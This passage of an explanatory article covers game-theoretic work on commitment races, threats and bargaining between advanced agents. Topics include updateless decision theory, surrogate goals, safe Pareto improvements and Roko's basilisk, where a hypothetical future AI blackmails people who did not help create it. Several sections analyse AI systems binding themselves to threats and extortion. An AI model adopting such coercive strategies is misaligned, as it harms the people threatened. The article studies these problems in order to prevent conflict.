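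A commitment can only influence someone who knows about it. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that a driver in the game of Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. If both wore blindfolds, neither would have a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is much like making a commitment. The blindfolded driver acts on what she already believed and hopes the other driver will notice and adapt, so two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will still crash.

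### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky told Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He would reject an unfair demand often enough that the other player wouldn't gain by making it, however early they had committed to it. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents must defect against each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He recommends similar doubt about the idea that whoever commits first in the ultimatum game gets $9 of the $10, especially if the winner is the agent that has thought less.

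Kokotajlo largely agreed, since an agent who reasons like this isn't a consequentialist in his sense. But he worried that people might build AI systems that are consequentialist in that sense. If asked today for an account of rationality, an expert would probably suggest CDT, EDT or the game theorist's rule of making the best response to one's opponent.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is also weaker than it looks, because the threatener and the target disagree about which equilibrium is better. The twins both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to coordinate on it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) calls the twins' situation a collective action problem and the threat situation a bargaining problem. He thinks conditional commitments like FairBot's can solve collective action problems,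 but that greater ability doesn't obviously solve bargaining problems.

Yudkowsky's policy is supposed to influence the other player's incentives, but a commenter raised the further objection that the other player could try to influence his instead, by finding out what he considers fair and punishing him for any difference from their own view. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents wouldn't play in a way that rewards whoever is more sophisticated, and that if he met someone who did, he would refuse every offer below $9. The commenter accepted that a very capable agent could do this but asked why most of them would, since an agent who refuses $1 loses the dollar too.

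Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was also less confident. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. He thought the solution might simply be for everyone to race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

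### Whether capable agents would avoid the clash

DiGiovanni argues that very capable agents could still end up in a fight that harms both sides, because a policy can turn out badly and still have been the best choice given what the agent knew. In the constructed game, a fight leaves the threatener with −4 and the target with −50, and both regret it. But a threatener who believes that y is 40% expects to gain 14 × 0.4 − 4 = 1.6 by binding himself, so the risk looks worthwhile to him.

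DiGiovanni's main target is the advice to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. Even if everyone agreed on what is fair, he says, this would solve the problem only under one of two assumptions:

1. Nearly all agents capable enough to matter will follow the same advice.
2. The other party will choose the best response to your policy.

He doubts the second assumption because you aren't choosing a best response to their policy. You hold to your own policy so that nobody can exploit you, and they may hold to theirs for the same reason.

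The first assumption would be plausible if all capable agents reasoned alike, because each could suppose that the others would be fair if she was. But two agents who share a decision theory can still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts when the full calculation is too long. Experience wouldn't necessarily make them reason alike either, because the best way to bargain depends on the other party, and they may have bargained with different ones. DiGiovanni also sees no clear reason to expect followers of FDT to outcompete followers of CDT, who can commit in advance to any policy that benefits them.

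The case for refusing assumes that the threatener's behaviour depends on the output of the agent's decision function. If it doesn't, an FDT agent pays. FDT doesn't guarantee this dependence, and a threatener who understands FDT has a reason to prevent it.

DiGiovanni quotes a writer called Udell, who replies that a machine could commit before Yudkowsky only "by accident", because it would have to bind itself before it understood why that was valuable. This may be true, but a threatener that commits by accident is just as dangerous to the target.

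DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He argues only that the usual arguments don't establish that they will.

### Updateless agents and their starting beliefs

An updateless agent may seem to have no need to race to commit, because she can do whatever she would have wanted to commit to earlier. Soto illustrates this advantage with *counterfactual mugging*. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads.

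Agents may start with very different beliefs about each other. Suppose the threatener initially believes that y is 40%, while the target believes that only 5% of threateners would threaten someone who refuses. She expects to lose 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so her policy is to refuse. He expects to gain 1.6 on average by binding himself, so he does. She refuses, he carries out the threat, and they end up with −50 and −4 respectively, although each followed the policy that looked best at the start. If he had initially believed that y was 20%, he would have expected to lose 1.2 by binding himself and would have left her alone.

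They could avoid this by learning more about each other before they settle on their policies. But Soto points out that an agent who lets her choice depend on what she learns about another agent gives that agent power over her. For example, if you are known to be aggressive only when your opponent isn't, your opponent should be aggressive. Even guessing what your opponent will do can give them this power.

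She also can't learn everything first and then decide which information to use, because that decision would depend on the information. Soto concludes that agents have to trade the benefits of learning against those of being hard to influence, and that how they balance the two depends on their starting beliefs. DiGiovanni similarly says that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are basically back in a game of Chicken where both choose at once.

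Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a rational updateless agent shouldn't be afraid of information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Learning therefore can't hurt it unless someone accepts a loss to punish it for learning. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes. His trade-off is about whether the agent's later choices should depend on what it learns, and the agent has to decide that using its starting beliefs.

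Another commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such agents would have no reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races would be much less dangerous. Soto replied that other agents might break this rule if they saw an advantage in doing so. The commenter was willing to accept some losses for a simpler theory.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve. More capable agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share. He accepts that coordination might improve faster, but says this needs a separate argument.

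It's also unclear which agents would last longer. Soto compares those who stake everything on their starting beliefs to gamblers who maximise their expected winnings, who tend not to survive as long as more cautious gamblers. Agents who adapt to everything they learn avoid fights but may lose most of what they have to agents who exploit them.

### Committing to ignore commitments

A target could try to preempt the threatener by resolving to ignore even threateners who have bound themselves. Parfit considered a similar move in 1984. He imagined sharing a desert island with someone who always carries out threats and who forces him to work by threatening to blow up the island. Parfit could end his slavery by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats. He remarks that the threatener has "foolishly" not threatened to ignore this change in him. If the threatener had, Parfit would have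 needed to ignore that threat as well.

The constructed game shows what she would gain from such a resolve. Suppose that a share u of potential threateners have bound themselves to threaten her regardless, and that the rest threaten her only if she would pay them. She has three policies to choose from:

- paying everyone costs her 10,
- paying only bound threateners costs her 10u on average,
- refusing everyone costs her 50u on average.

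If u is fixed and lies between 0 and 1, she does best to pay only bound threateners. But that gives threateners a reason to bind themselves. Let v be the share who would do so if she refused everyone, and u the share who would do so if she paid bound threateners. Refusing everyone is better when

50v < 10u

Refusing is therefore better for her only if her willingness to pay bound threateners would make them more than five times as common. The threshold is five because the damage is five times the demand, and the same ratio set the threshold for refusing a blackmailer who makes mistakes.

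This applies the original argument for refusing to the threatener's decision to commit. It again assumes that his decision depends on the target's policy. But he can resolve to ignore her policy when deciding whether to commit, and she can resolve to ignore that he has done so. Adding further commitments doesn't help, because each party can always copy the other's last one.

One commenter on precommitment argued that no purely abstract solution can favour the target, because any method she uses to protect herself could also work for the blackmailer. The commenter guessed that two very advanced agents would recognise this and look for a compromise, but found it hard to say what they would agree on if only one could threaten the other.

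The agents could also choose their policies as if they didn't know which of them they would turn out to be. In the constructed game, an agent with an even chance of being either party averages 0 in both equilibria and −27 if the parties clash. This gives her a reason to avoid clashing but no reason to prefer one equilibrium over the other. A critic of the idea added that some agents with very unusual preferences might still choose to be aggressive, in case they turned out to be the powerful party.

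In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a civilisation can protect itself by locking itself into a policy of refusal and retaliation before it simulates any possible threatener. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) A threatener would then see that threats against it were useless and would threaten only civilisations that hadn't committed. An obvious weakness is that the threatener can also commit before simulating the civilisation.

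Its author backed down within days. In a note of 13 April, the author doubted whether both parties could think clearly enough about what to commit to, and in a note of 16 April reported a "potentially fatal flaw". The author no longer claimed that an agent could easily resist influence by committing before simulating anyone, but still hoped that, if both sides raced and their commitments overlapped slightly, the scheme could keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

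Kokotajlo points out that nobody can exploit a rock, because nobody gains anything by threatening it. The same is true of an agent who never gives in, so she can't be blackmailed. But a threatener who has committed to threatening everyone may still harm her, and if there are enough such threateners, she would do better to give in.

Kokotajlo thinks most agents will have some defences against exploitation, whether evolved or learned. Bullies would then waste resources on fights, and their victims might gang up on them. In the constructed game, this amounts to expecting y to be below 29%.

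### What would settle the dispute

Yudkowsky rejects the premise that a rational target gives in once she sees that a threatener is committed. If he is right, a threatener who understands his targets has no reason to commit. DiGiovanni and Soto reject the premise that the threatener's policy will respond to the target's, or match it because the two agents reason alike. These positions are compatible. If almost no capable agent would give in but a few threateners believed otherwise, threats would be rare, but threateners would usually carry them out.

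Yudkowsky and Soto therefore disagree largely about what capable agents will believe about each other when they commit. Yudkowsky's position would be much stronger if someone proved that agents with a wide range of starting beliefs come to expect firm refusal before they commit. A proof that plausible starting beliefs can trap agents in incompatible policies, however capable they later become, would greatly strengthen Soto's.

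Soto mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor, which suggests that updateless policies aren't very hard to compute and do well in the long run. But the work assumes there isn't too much information an agent would be better off not learning. In a commitment race, the other party's commitment is that kind of information, so the result may not cover the disputed cases.

Other researchers are trying to make clashes less harmful without first working out who would give way. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to leave no player worse off. DiGiovanni considers them the closest thing he knows to a general solution to bargaining problems, but he doesn't think they are certain to work.

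## Policies between paying and refusing outright

A target who always pays gives people a reason to threaten her, but if she always refuses, she suffers every threat that someone carries out anyway. Several proposals try to reduce one of these problems without worsening the other.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game over $10 thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers her $3. If proposers know she will accept, they will keep offering $3 or less. If she always rejects, she gives up $3 each time, even when the proposer honestly thought $3 was fair.

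She can instead accept with a probability just under 5/7. At 70%, the proposer expects 0.7 × $7 = $4.90, slightly less than the $5 he would keep by making a fair offer, so he has no reason to offer $3. If he does anyway, she still gets $2.10 on average. For any offer of x dollars below $5, her probability of accepting must stay below 5/(10 − x), so she can accept an offer of $1 almost 56% of the time.

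Shlomi explains the rule this way in a forum comment and traces it to a post by Yudkowsky, but that post is about payoffs, not probabilities. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) considers four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma between players who can read each other's code. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Your opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and he would get 14, and your 9 is more than the 8 you would get if you both always defected. But if he knows you will accept this, he has no reason to offer to cooperate in all four rounds, which would give you 12 each.

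Yudkowsky proposes accepting less than your fair share only if the other player also ends up with less than the fair outcome would have given him. This leaves room for a compromise when both players are sincere but disagree about what is fair:

| Outcome | You | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair in your view | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Fair in his view | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| A compromise both can accept | 10 | 11 | 21 |
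| Both always defect | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If you accepted 11 and 13, people would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. The moves in this game can't produce exactly those numbers, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If you accept 10 and 11, he gains nothing by disagreeing, since he would have had 12 under your proposal. He can accept for the same reason. Because you disagree, the two of you lose 3 units in total, compared with 8 if you both refuse to deal.

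Random rejection also hurts sincere players. If the proposer honestly believes that $3 is fair, a responder who accepts 70% of the time leaves them both with nothing in three games out of ten, and together they lose $3 per game on average. She can't make an exception for honest proposers unless she can recognise them.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player what the *other* thinks is fair for him. You would get 11 and your opponent 12, both more than in the compromise. The drawback is that neither player's idea of fairness then affects his own payoff. Another commenter pointed out that a slightly spiteful player could therefore reduce your payoff without reducing his own. He could also threaten to do so.

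How heavily to penalise unfair offers depends on how other responders behave. If some always accept $3 and the rest accept it 70% of the time, offering $3 is more profitable than making a fair offer once more than about 5% of responders always accept. If the rest accept only 60% of the time, that threshold rises to about 29%, but a sincere disagreement about what is fair then wastes $4 on average instead of $3.

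The same method works for threats. In the game from the previous section, the threatener demands 10, and carrying out the threat costs him 4 and the target 50. He gains by threatening her only if the chance that she pays is above 2/7, so she can pay 28% of the time without making threats profitable. If a threatener has committed to threatening her regardless, she loses 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 50 = 38.8 on average, instead of the 50 she would lose by always refusing.

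Paying at random saves the agent much more when the threat is costly to carry out. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail wants $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000 by publishing. Even if the agent pays 99.9% of the time, he expects to lose $1 by blackmailing her. If he blackmails her anyway, she loses about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refuses. But if carrying out a threat costs nothing, any chance of payment makes it worthwhile, so she has to refuse every time. The blackmailer must also know her odds but be unable to predict the draw, because otherwise he would threaten her only when she was going to pay.

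### Bargaining solutions that threats cannot shift

Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asks only how to act on it. A series of forum posts in 2022 looked for such a definition, starting from the *CoCo value* (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which applies to games where the players can pay each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains that this value depends on an imaginary contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. With two players, each gets half the largest total they could reach together, then the loser of the contest pays the winner half the margin.

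The CoCo value rewards people for being able to hurt others. In the threat game, the largest total payoff is 0. In the imaginary contest, the threatener carries out the threat, because he loses 4 and she loses 50, which puts him 46 ahead. The CoCo value therefore gives him half of that lead, 23, at her expense, which is more than twice what he demanded. If he could make her lose 100 while still losing only 4 himself, he would get 48.

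The *ROSE value* is meant to prevent this. Giving one player in a two-player game a button that destroys part of the other's payoff doesn't change the game's ROSE value, so the target would owe the threatener nothing. For games in which one player acts and the other can only pay, a few natural requirements, including immunity to threats, provably allow only one solution. Nobody had proved this for two-player games in general.

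One commenter objected that the solution would ruin an honest baker. Once he has baked a loaf, he can only hand it over or throw it away, and the ROSE value gives him a cent for it. Refusing to hand it over without payment counts as a threat, as it would under the purpose test, but he could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes. The solution's inventor suspected that some conditional threats would still work against it, and had no argument that rational agents would arrive at it on their own.

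### Surrogate goals

A target can also try to change what people threaten. If she comes to care about something harmless as much as she cares about what they would otherwise attack, they may threaten the harmless thing instead. Her new concern is called a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

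Imagine a target who comes to hate being shot with a water pistol as much as being shot with a gun. The threatener demands 10, as before. Using the gun would cost him 4 and using the water pistol would cost him 3. She is 90% likely to pay in either case:

| | Threat with a gun | Threat with a water pistol |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener expects to gain** | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 8.7 |
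| **Target expects to lose, by her original goals** | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The threatener prefers the water pistol, and the target is better off by 5 because nobody shoots her with a real gun. She still hands over money as often as before. But a target who always refuses can use a surrogate goal too, and if someone carries out a threat against her anyway, she is sprayed with water instead of shot.

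This works only if the threatener is no worse off with the new threat. If she paid only 80% of the time when he threatened her with the water pistol, he would expect 8 − 0.6 = 7.4 and would go back to the gun. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* calls her policy *concession-equivalent* if she is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. She only has to change how she responds to surrogate threats, not her values in general.

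She will be tempted to cheat, because by her original goals a soaking isn't worth paying to avoid. The threatener must therefore believe that she really has changed. If he has doubts, she can compensate him by choosing a surrogate that makes the threat cost him less to carry out. If it costs him 3, he prefers the water pistol when he thinks she is at least 89.3% likely to pay. If it costs 1, the threshold is 87.3%. But lower costs also make threats more tempting. Binding oneself to threaten everyone was worthwhile if more than 29% of targets would pay. That threshold falls to 23% if carrying out the threat costs 3, and to 9% if it costs 1.

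When she adopts the surrogate goal may matter too. If she decides how hard to bargain after she knows that failed bargaining will only get her wet, she has reason to refuse more often, and the threatener has reason to ignore the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni says surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Safe Pareto improvements

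A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Parties struggle to agree on one when they disagree about what would happen without it. For example, two drivers in a game of Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a fair coin toss to decide who swerves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for changes that are Pareto improvements however the game would have been played without them.

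In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each has appointed a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default, each country also sends its army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, they fight a war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war:

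| | Default | With the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3 each (war) | 1 each |
| **One demands** | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| **Neither demands** | 1 each | 1 each |

The representatives act as if the −3 still applied, so they have the same reasons to demand or hold back as before. The outcome changes only if they would have gone to war, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries don't need to know how likely war was. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of this game, the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

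The new game is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) on the old one if every player is certain to do at least as well when the representatives play it as when they play the original. To prove this in particular cases, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Their main result is that an SPI exists exactly when the outcomes of the two games correspond so that no player loses. Deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

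This construction needs spare options, such as staying unarmed, to serve as the harmless version of the conflict, and ordinary Chicken has none. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players first play a *token game*, whose moves have no effect until the players commit to act on the result. Their *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) adds payments, including some from outsiders.

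Suppose two drivers get −9 each if they crash and a combined 6 otherwise. Instead of risking a real crash, they write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If both write "dare", they pay 24 to whoever holds a certain contract, which leaves them with −9 each, so the choice on paper has the same stakes as the one on the road. They sell the contract beforehand. If each writes "dare" one time in six, it is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and they share that money whatever they write. The buyer has to estimate how likely it is that both will write "dare", but the drivers don't.

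Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games had SPIs substantially more often when the players could pay each other or commit to destroying some of their own payoff. However, allowing payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use.

### Whether each side would adopt one by itself

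In the desert example, neither country should disarm alone, because the other could then invade. Each country therefore makes its instruction conditional on the other's. In some games, one player can create an SPI without changing the other's instructions, but not in all.

Being better than the default is also not enough to justify choosing an SPI, because a country might do better still by telling its representative to bargain harder. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs.

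*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each player would choose an SPI for selfish reasons. The players submit programs that can read each other. In one example, two people want to meet. The first prefers slot 1, which is worth 3 to her and 1 to him. The second prefers slot 2, which is worth 1 to her and 3 to him. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each program accepts only its owner's favourite slot, the two people don't meet and both get nothing.

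A *renegotiation program* makes the same demands as before. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, it switches to a better outcome that both would accept, such as slot 3, if there is one. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers some renegotiation program to one that doesn't renegotiate, provided she is certain that nobody will punish her for being willing to renegotiate, and she renegotiates when otherwise indifferent. Under similar assumptions, each player is also willing to renegotiate at least as far as the point where both get the lowest payoff they could each have in any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1 each, so neither player does worse than she would by giving in completely.

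How much this guarantee helps depends on the game. In dividing $10, a player who gives in completely gets nothing, which is also what she gets if bargaining fails, so the guarantee doesn't help her. It helps more when conflict is worse than surrender. In the threat game, the fallback gives the threatener 0 and the target −10. For example, the target could destroy the 10 the threatener demanded instead of handing it over. Both prefer this to conflict, which gives them −4 and −50.

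But the fallback also removes the threatener's risk. If he binds himself, he now loses nothing when targets refuse, so he would profit if even 1% of them paid. Without the fallback, he needed more than 29% to pay. DiGiovanni recognises a problem of this kind in the 2024 paper, where one algorithm invites exploitation by offering its fallback unconditionally. He expects that offering it only if the other side doesn't bargain harder would fix this, but says the details still need checking.

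Several other assumptions remain open in DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The 2024 proofs assume that the players commit simultaneously, but in a commitment race one may move first. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption. Each player must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program. Otherwise, the player can't tell whether the other's program has raised its demands because an SPI is available.

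Researchers disagree about when an agent counts as raising its demands. Under one standard, it hasn't raised them if it demands the same whether or not the other party takes part in the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A stricter standard requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other party wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have settled on 50% without the prospect of an SPI, meets the first standard but fails the second.

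DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs anyway, but worries that the systems or their developers might rule SPIs out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and has published *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior & reasoning*, a guide to starting that work. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, which introduces a training programme, estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers.

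## What the two parties must know about each other: the case of Roko's basilisk

In most of the cases so far, the target has received a demand from the threatener or can read his program. An agent who has no contact with a threatener has to work out that he exists, what he wants and whether he would carry out his threat. The third part of the LessWrong editors' claim is that following through on such a threat also takes a large amount of shared information and trust between the parties. They add that neither seems to exist in the case of Roko's basilisk.

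### Roko's argument

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument against giving a future AI the goal that Yudkowsky had proposed, humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI with this goal would pursue what people want while leaving room for their morals to improve. Roko reasoned that if it were powerful, it would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known about the dangers to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the policy would give more. The AI would especially target those who had thought about this argument, because they were the most likely to predict what it would do. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but thought it was the kind of injustice a utilitarian would commit. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after a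 mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put you at risk.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* corrects the claim, made in many later accounts, that he urged people to help build it. Another user told him that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the gates of the institute now called MIRI, not more donations. Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the AI to have a different goal that would prevent it from punishing people who were trying to reduce the danger.

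Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. The users who commented on Roko's post promptly rejected his argument, but many outsiders took the ban as a sign that the forum's users believed it, and a 2014 article in *Slate* described them as "freaked out" by it. Of the 1,469 people who answered a question about the argument in a 2016 survey of the forum's wider community, 72% said it was incorrect, 23% said it was correct but its conclusions didn't apply, and 5% said it was correct. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had been afraid that someone might repair some version of the idea, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it.

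### Alice and Bob

The LessWrong editors restate the argument with two agents. Alice lives first and Bob lives later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows the program exactly and is certain it will run one day. Bob's threat can therefore influence her before he exists.

If Bob followed CDT, he couldn't threaten Alice. By the time he runs, she has either left the money or not, and punishing her can't change that. He would consider punishment a waste of resources, and Alice could learn this by reading his program. An EDT Bob who already knew what she had done wouldn't punish her either, for the same reason that an EDT hitchhiker doesn't pay once she is safe in the city.

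A Bob who follows timeless or updateless decision theory may behave differently. If Alice has an accurate model of him, she in effect has a copy of his program in her head, and the copy makes the same decision about punishing her as he does. The editors compare this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program, but the hitchhiker's problem seems a closer match. Like the driver, Alice acts on a prediction of what Bob will do later, and Bob, like the hitchhiker, has to follow through after she has acted.

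The users who rejected Roko's argument in 2010 mostly objected that an AI would have no reason to punish people for the past. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014 that this objection relies on causal decision theory (CDT). Anyone who thinks that rational twins can cooperate has reason to doubt CDT, so he needed another objection.

Alice could refuse to give in. Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed Alice would commit to resisting Bob's blackmail while still accepting trades that benefit both of them. In his original reply to Roko he called this an "obvious equilibrium", though he said that nobody had yet proved it formally. His 2014 objection applies even if Alice is willing to give in.

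### The bluffing objection

Bob wants Alice to believe his threat, but he would prefer not to use any resources carrying it out. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where your best outcome is to defect while the other player cooperates because she expects you to cooperate too. For Bob, defecting means letting Alice believe that he will punish her and then not doing it.

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that Alice's compliance is worth 10 to Bob and that punishing her costs him 4. His payoffs are:

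| | Alice complies | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob would carry out the threat** | 10 | −4 |
| **Bob is bluffing** | 10 | 0 |

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma isn't exact. A player in that game does better by defecting whatever the other player does, while Bob gains from bluffing only if Alice refuses, because if she complies he has no need to carry out the threat. But if her choice is held fixed, bluffing never leaves him worse off, so he has a reason to be sincere only if sincerity makes her more likely to comply.

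The inequality for threats from the hitchhiker section, (a − b)g > (1 − a)c, gives the same result. Here a is Alice's chance of complying if Bob would follow through, and b is her chance if he wouldn't. If she can't tell a bluff from a real threat, a equals b, so the left side is zero. Bob would then lose by following through, whichever decision theory he uses.

How well does Alice have to know him? Suppose her model of Bob predicts punishment with probability h if he would really punish her and with probability f if he is bluffing. She complies with probability k when her model predicts punishment, and never otherwise. Then a = hk and b = fk, and a policy of following through is worthwhile for Bob when

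k > c / ((h − f)g + hc)

With g = 10 and c = 4, this gives:

| Her model predicts punishment if he would punish | Her model predicts punishment if he is bluffing | How likely she must be to comply when convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | More than 29% |
| 90% | 10% | More than 34% |
| 90% | 50% | More than 53% |
| 90% | 80% | More than 87% |
| 90% | 90% | No probability is high enough |

The first row is the threshold from the section on commitment, where the target could see whether the threatener had bound himself. In the last row, Alice is nearly always right about a Bob who would punish her, but she makes the same prediction about a Bob who wouldn't, so her belief gives him no reason to punish anyone.

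### What each of them must know

For Bob's threat to work and for him to have a reason to carry it out, Alice must know that

- someone will run Bob's program,
- he wants her to do a particular thing,
- he will punish her if she refuses and spare her if she complies.

If he would punish her whatever she did, she would gain nothing by complying. Bob, for his part, must know that

- Alice refused,
- her model would have exposed him if he had been bluffing,
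- she would have been more likely to comply if the model had shown that he was sincere.

A future AI might learn from records whether Alice refused, but it would be much harder for it to establish that her model of it had depended on what it would really do. The LessWrong editors may be using "trust" to mean that Alice has to be confident that Bob will keep his word even when doing so leaves him worse off, and that Bob has to be confident that she could tell whether he would.

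Programs that read each other, as FairBot does, can have this knowledge. A person who imagines a future AI is in a very different position:

| | Programs that read each other | A person imagining a future AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the other exist?** | Each has received the other's code | Nobody knows which AIs people will build |
| **What does it want?** | The code may show this | She has to guess |
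| **Would it follow through?** | Sometimes provable | She would imagine the same AI if it were bluffing |
| **Does its choice depend on hers?** | Sometimes provable | Only if her model is accurate enough to affect what it should do |

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even if they tried to. The forum writer Raemon agrees in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023). He says that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as simulating it in enough detail to make a specific deal with it, and that he would want at least a planet-sized brain before he tried.

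Threateners elsewhere in the universe, or in other possible worlds, would be even harder to know about. A commenter on *Is acausal extortion possible* pointed out that we don't know whether other possible worlds exist, let alone what happens in them. Roko's AI would be in our own future, so people have some evidence about whether anyone will build it, but far less about how it would make decisions.

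An ordinary blackmailer can send evidence of the threat, like the letter in Mechanical Blackmail. Bob can't send a letter to someone who lived before him, so Alice has to supply both the threat and the evidence for it by her own reasoning.

### Why a target has little reason to find out

Two agents who want to cooperate also have to rule out a bluff, because an agent who promises an acausal favour would prefer to receive its partner's favour and then keep its own resources. But both agents gain from solving this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can verify each other's intentions can move from $1 each to $10 each, so each would spend up to $9 to make verification possible.

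Alice's incentives are the opposite. In the threat game from the section on commitment, her best outcome is the 0 she gets if nobody threatens her. If she can't tell a real threat from a bluff, and the threatener knows this, he has no reason to carry one out. Learning to tell the difference can give him a reason and can't benefit her, so Yudkowsky asks why anyone would make the effort. He thinks two AIs that knew a great deal about each other and badly wanted to cooperate might overcome this obstacle, but someone who would lose by overcoming it can leave it in place.

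This argument is weaker for an agent who wants to trade. To find out whether Bob would keep a promise, Alice has to learn how he behaves after she has acted, and she may then also know whether he would carry out a threat. The LessWrong editors recognise that new opportunities for contracts also create new opportunities for blackmail. Alice can stay ignorant of Bob, but then she gives up trade with him. If she wants the trade, she may have to rely on a policy of refusing threats, which runs into difficulties against a threatener who commits first.

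### Whether a rough model would be enough

One objection to Yudkowsky is that Alice may not need to know Bob in such detail. A partner in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't have to be a perfect copy, and people can predict some things about minds far more capable than their own. Someone who can't guess a chess program's next move can still predict that it will usually give up a pawn before a queen. Similarly, people might predict that a future AI will want to exist and will want resources.

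But predicting what the AI wants is different from predicting whether it will follow through. An AI that badly wanted to exist would be glad if people feared it, but once they had created it, it could still leave them alone. A rough model may be good enough if it is accurate about whether the AI will follow through. With the numbers above, even a model that is right 90% of the time about sincere threateners and wrong 80% of the time about bluffers gives Bob a reason to follow through if Alice is likely enough to comply. So Yudkowsky's objection requires only that a person's beliefs about the AI would be the same whether or not it was bluffing, not that every model short of a full simulation is useless. That seems a fair description of beliefs that come from reading a forum post.

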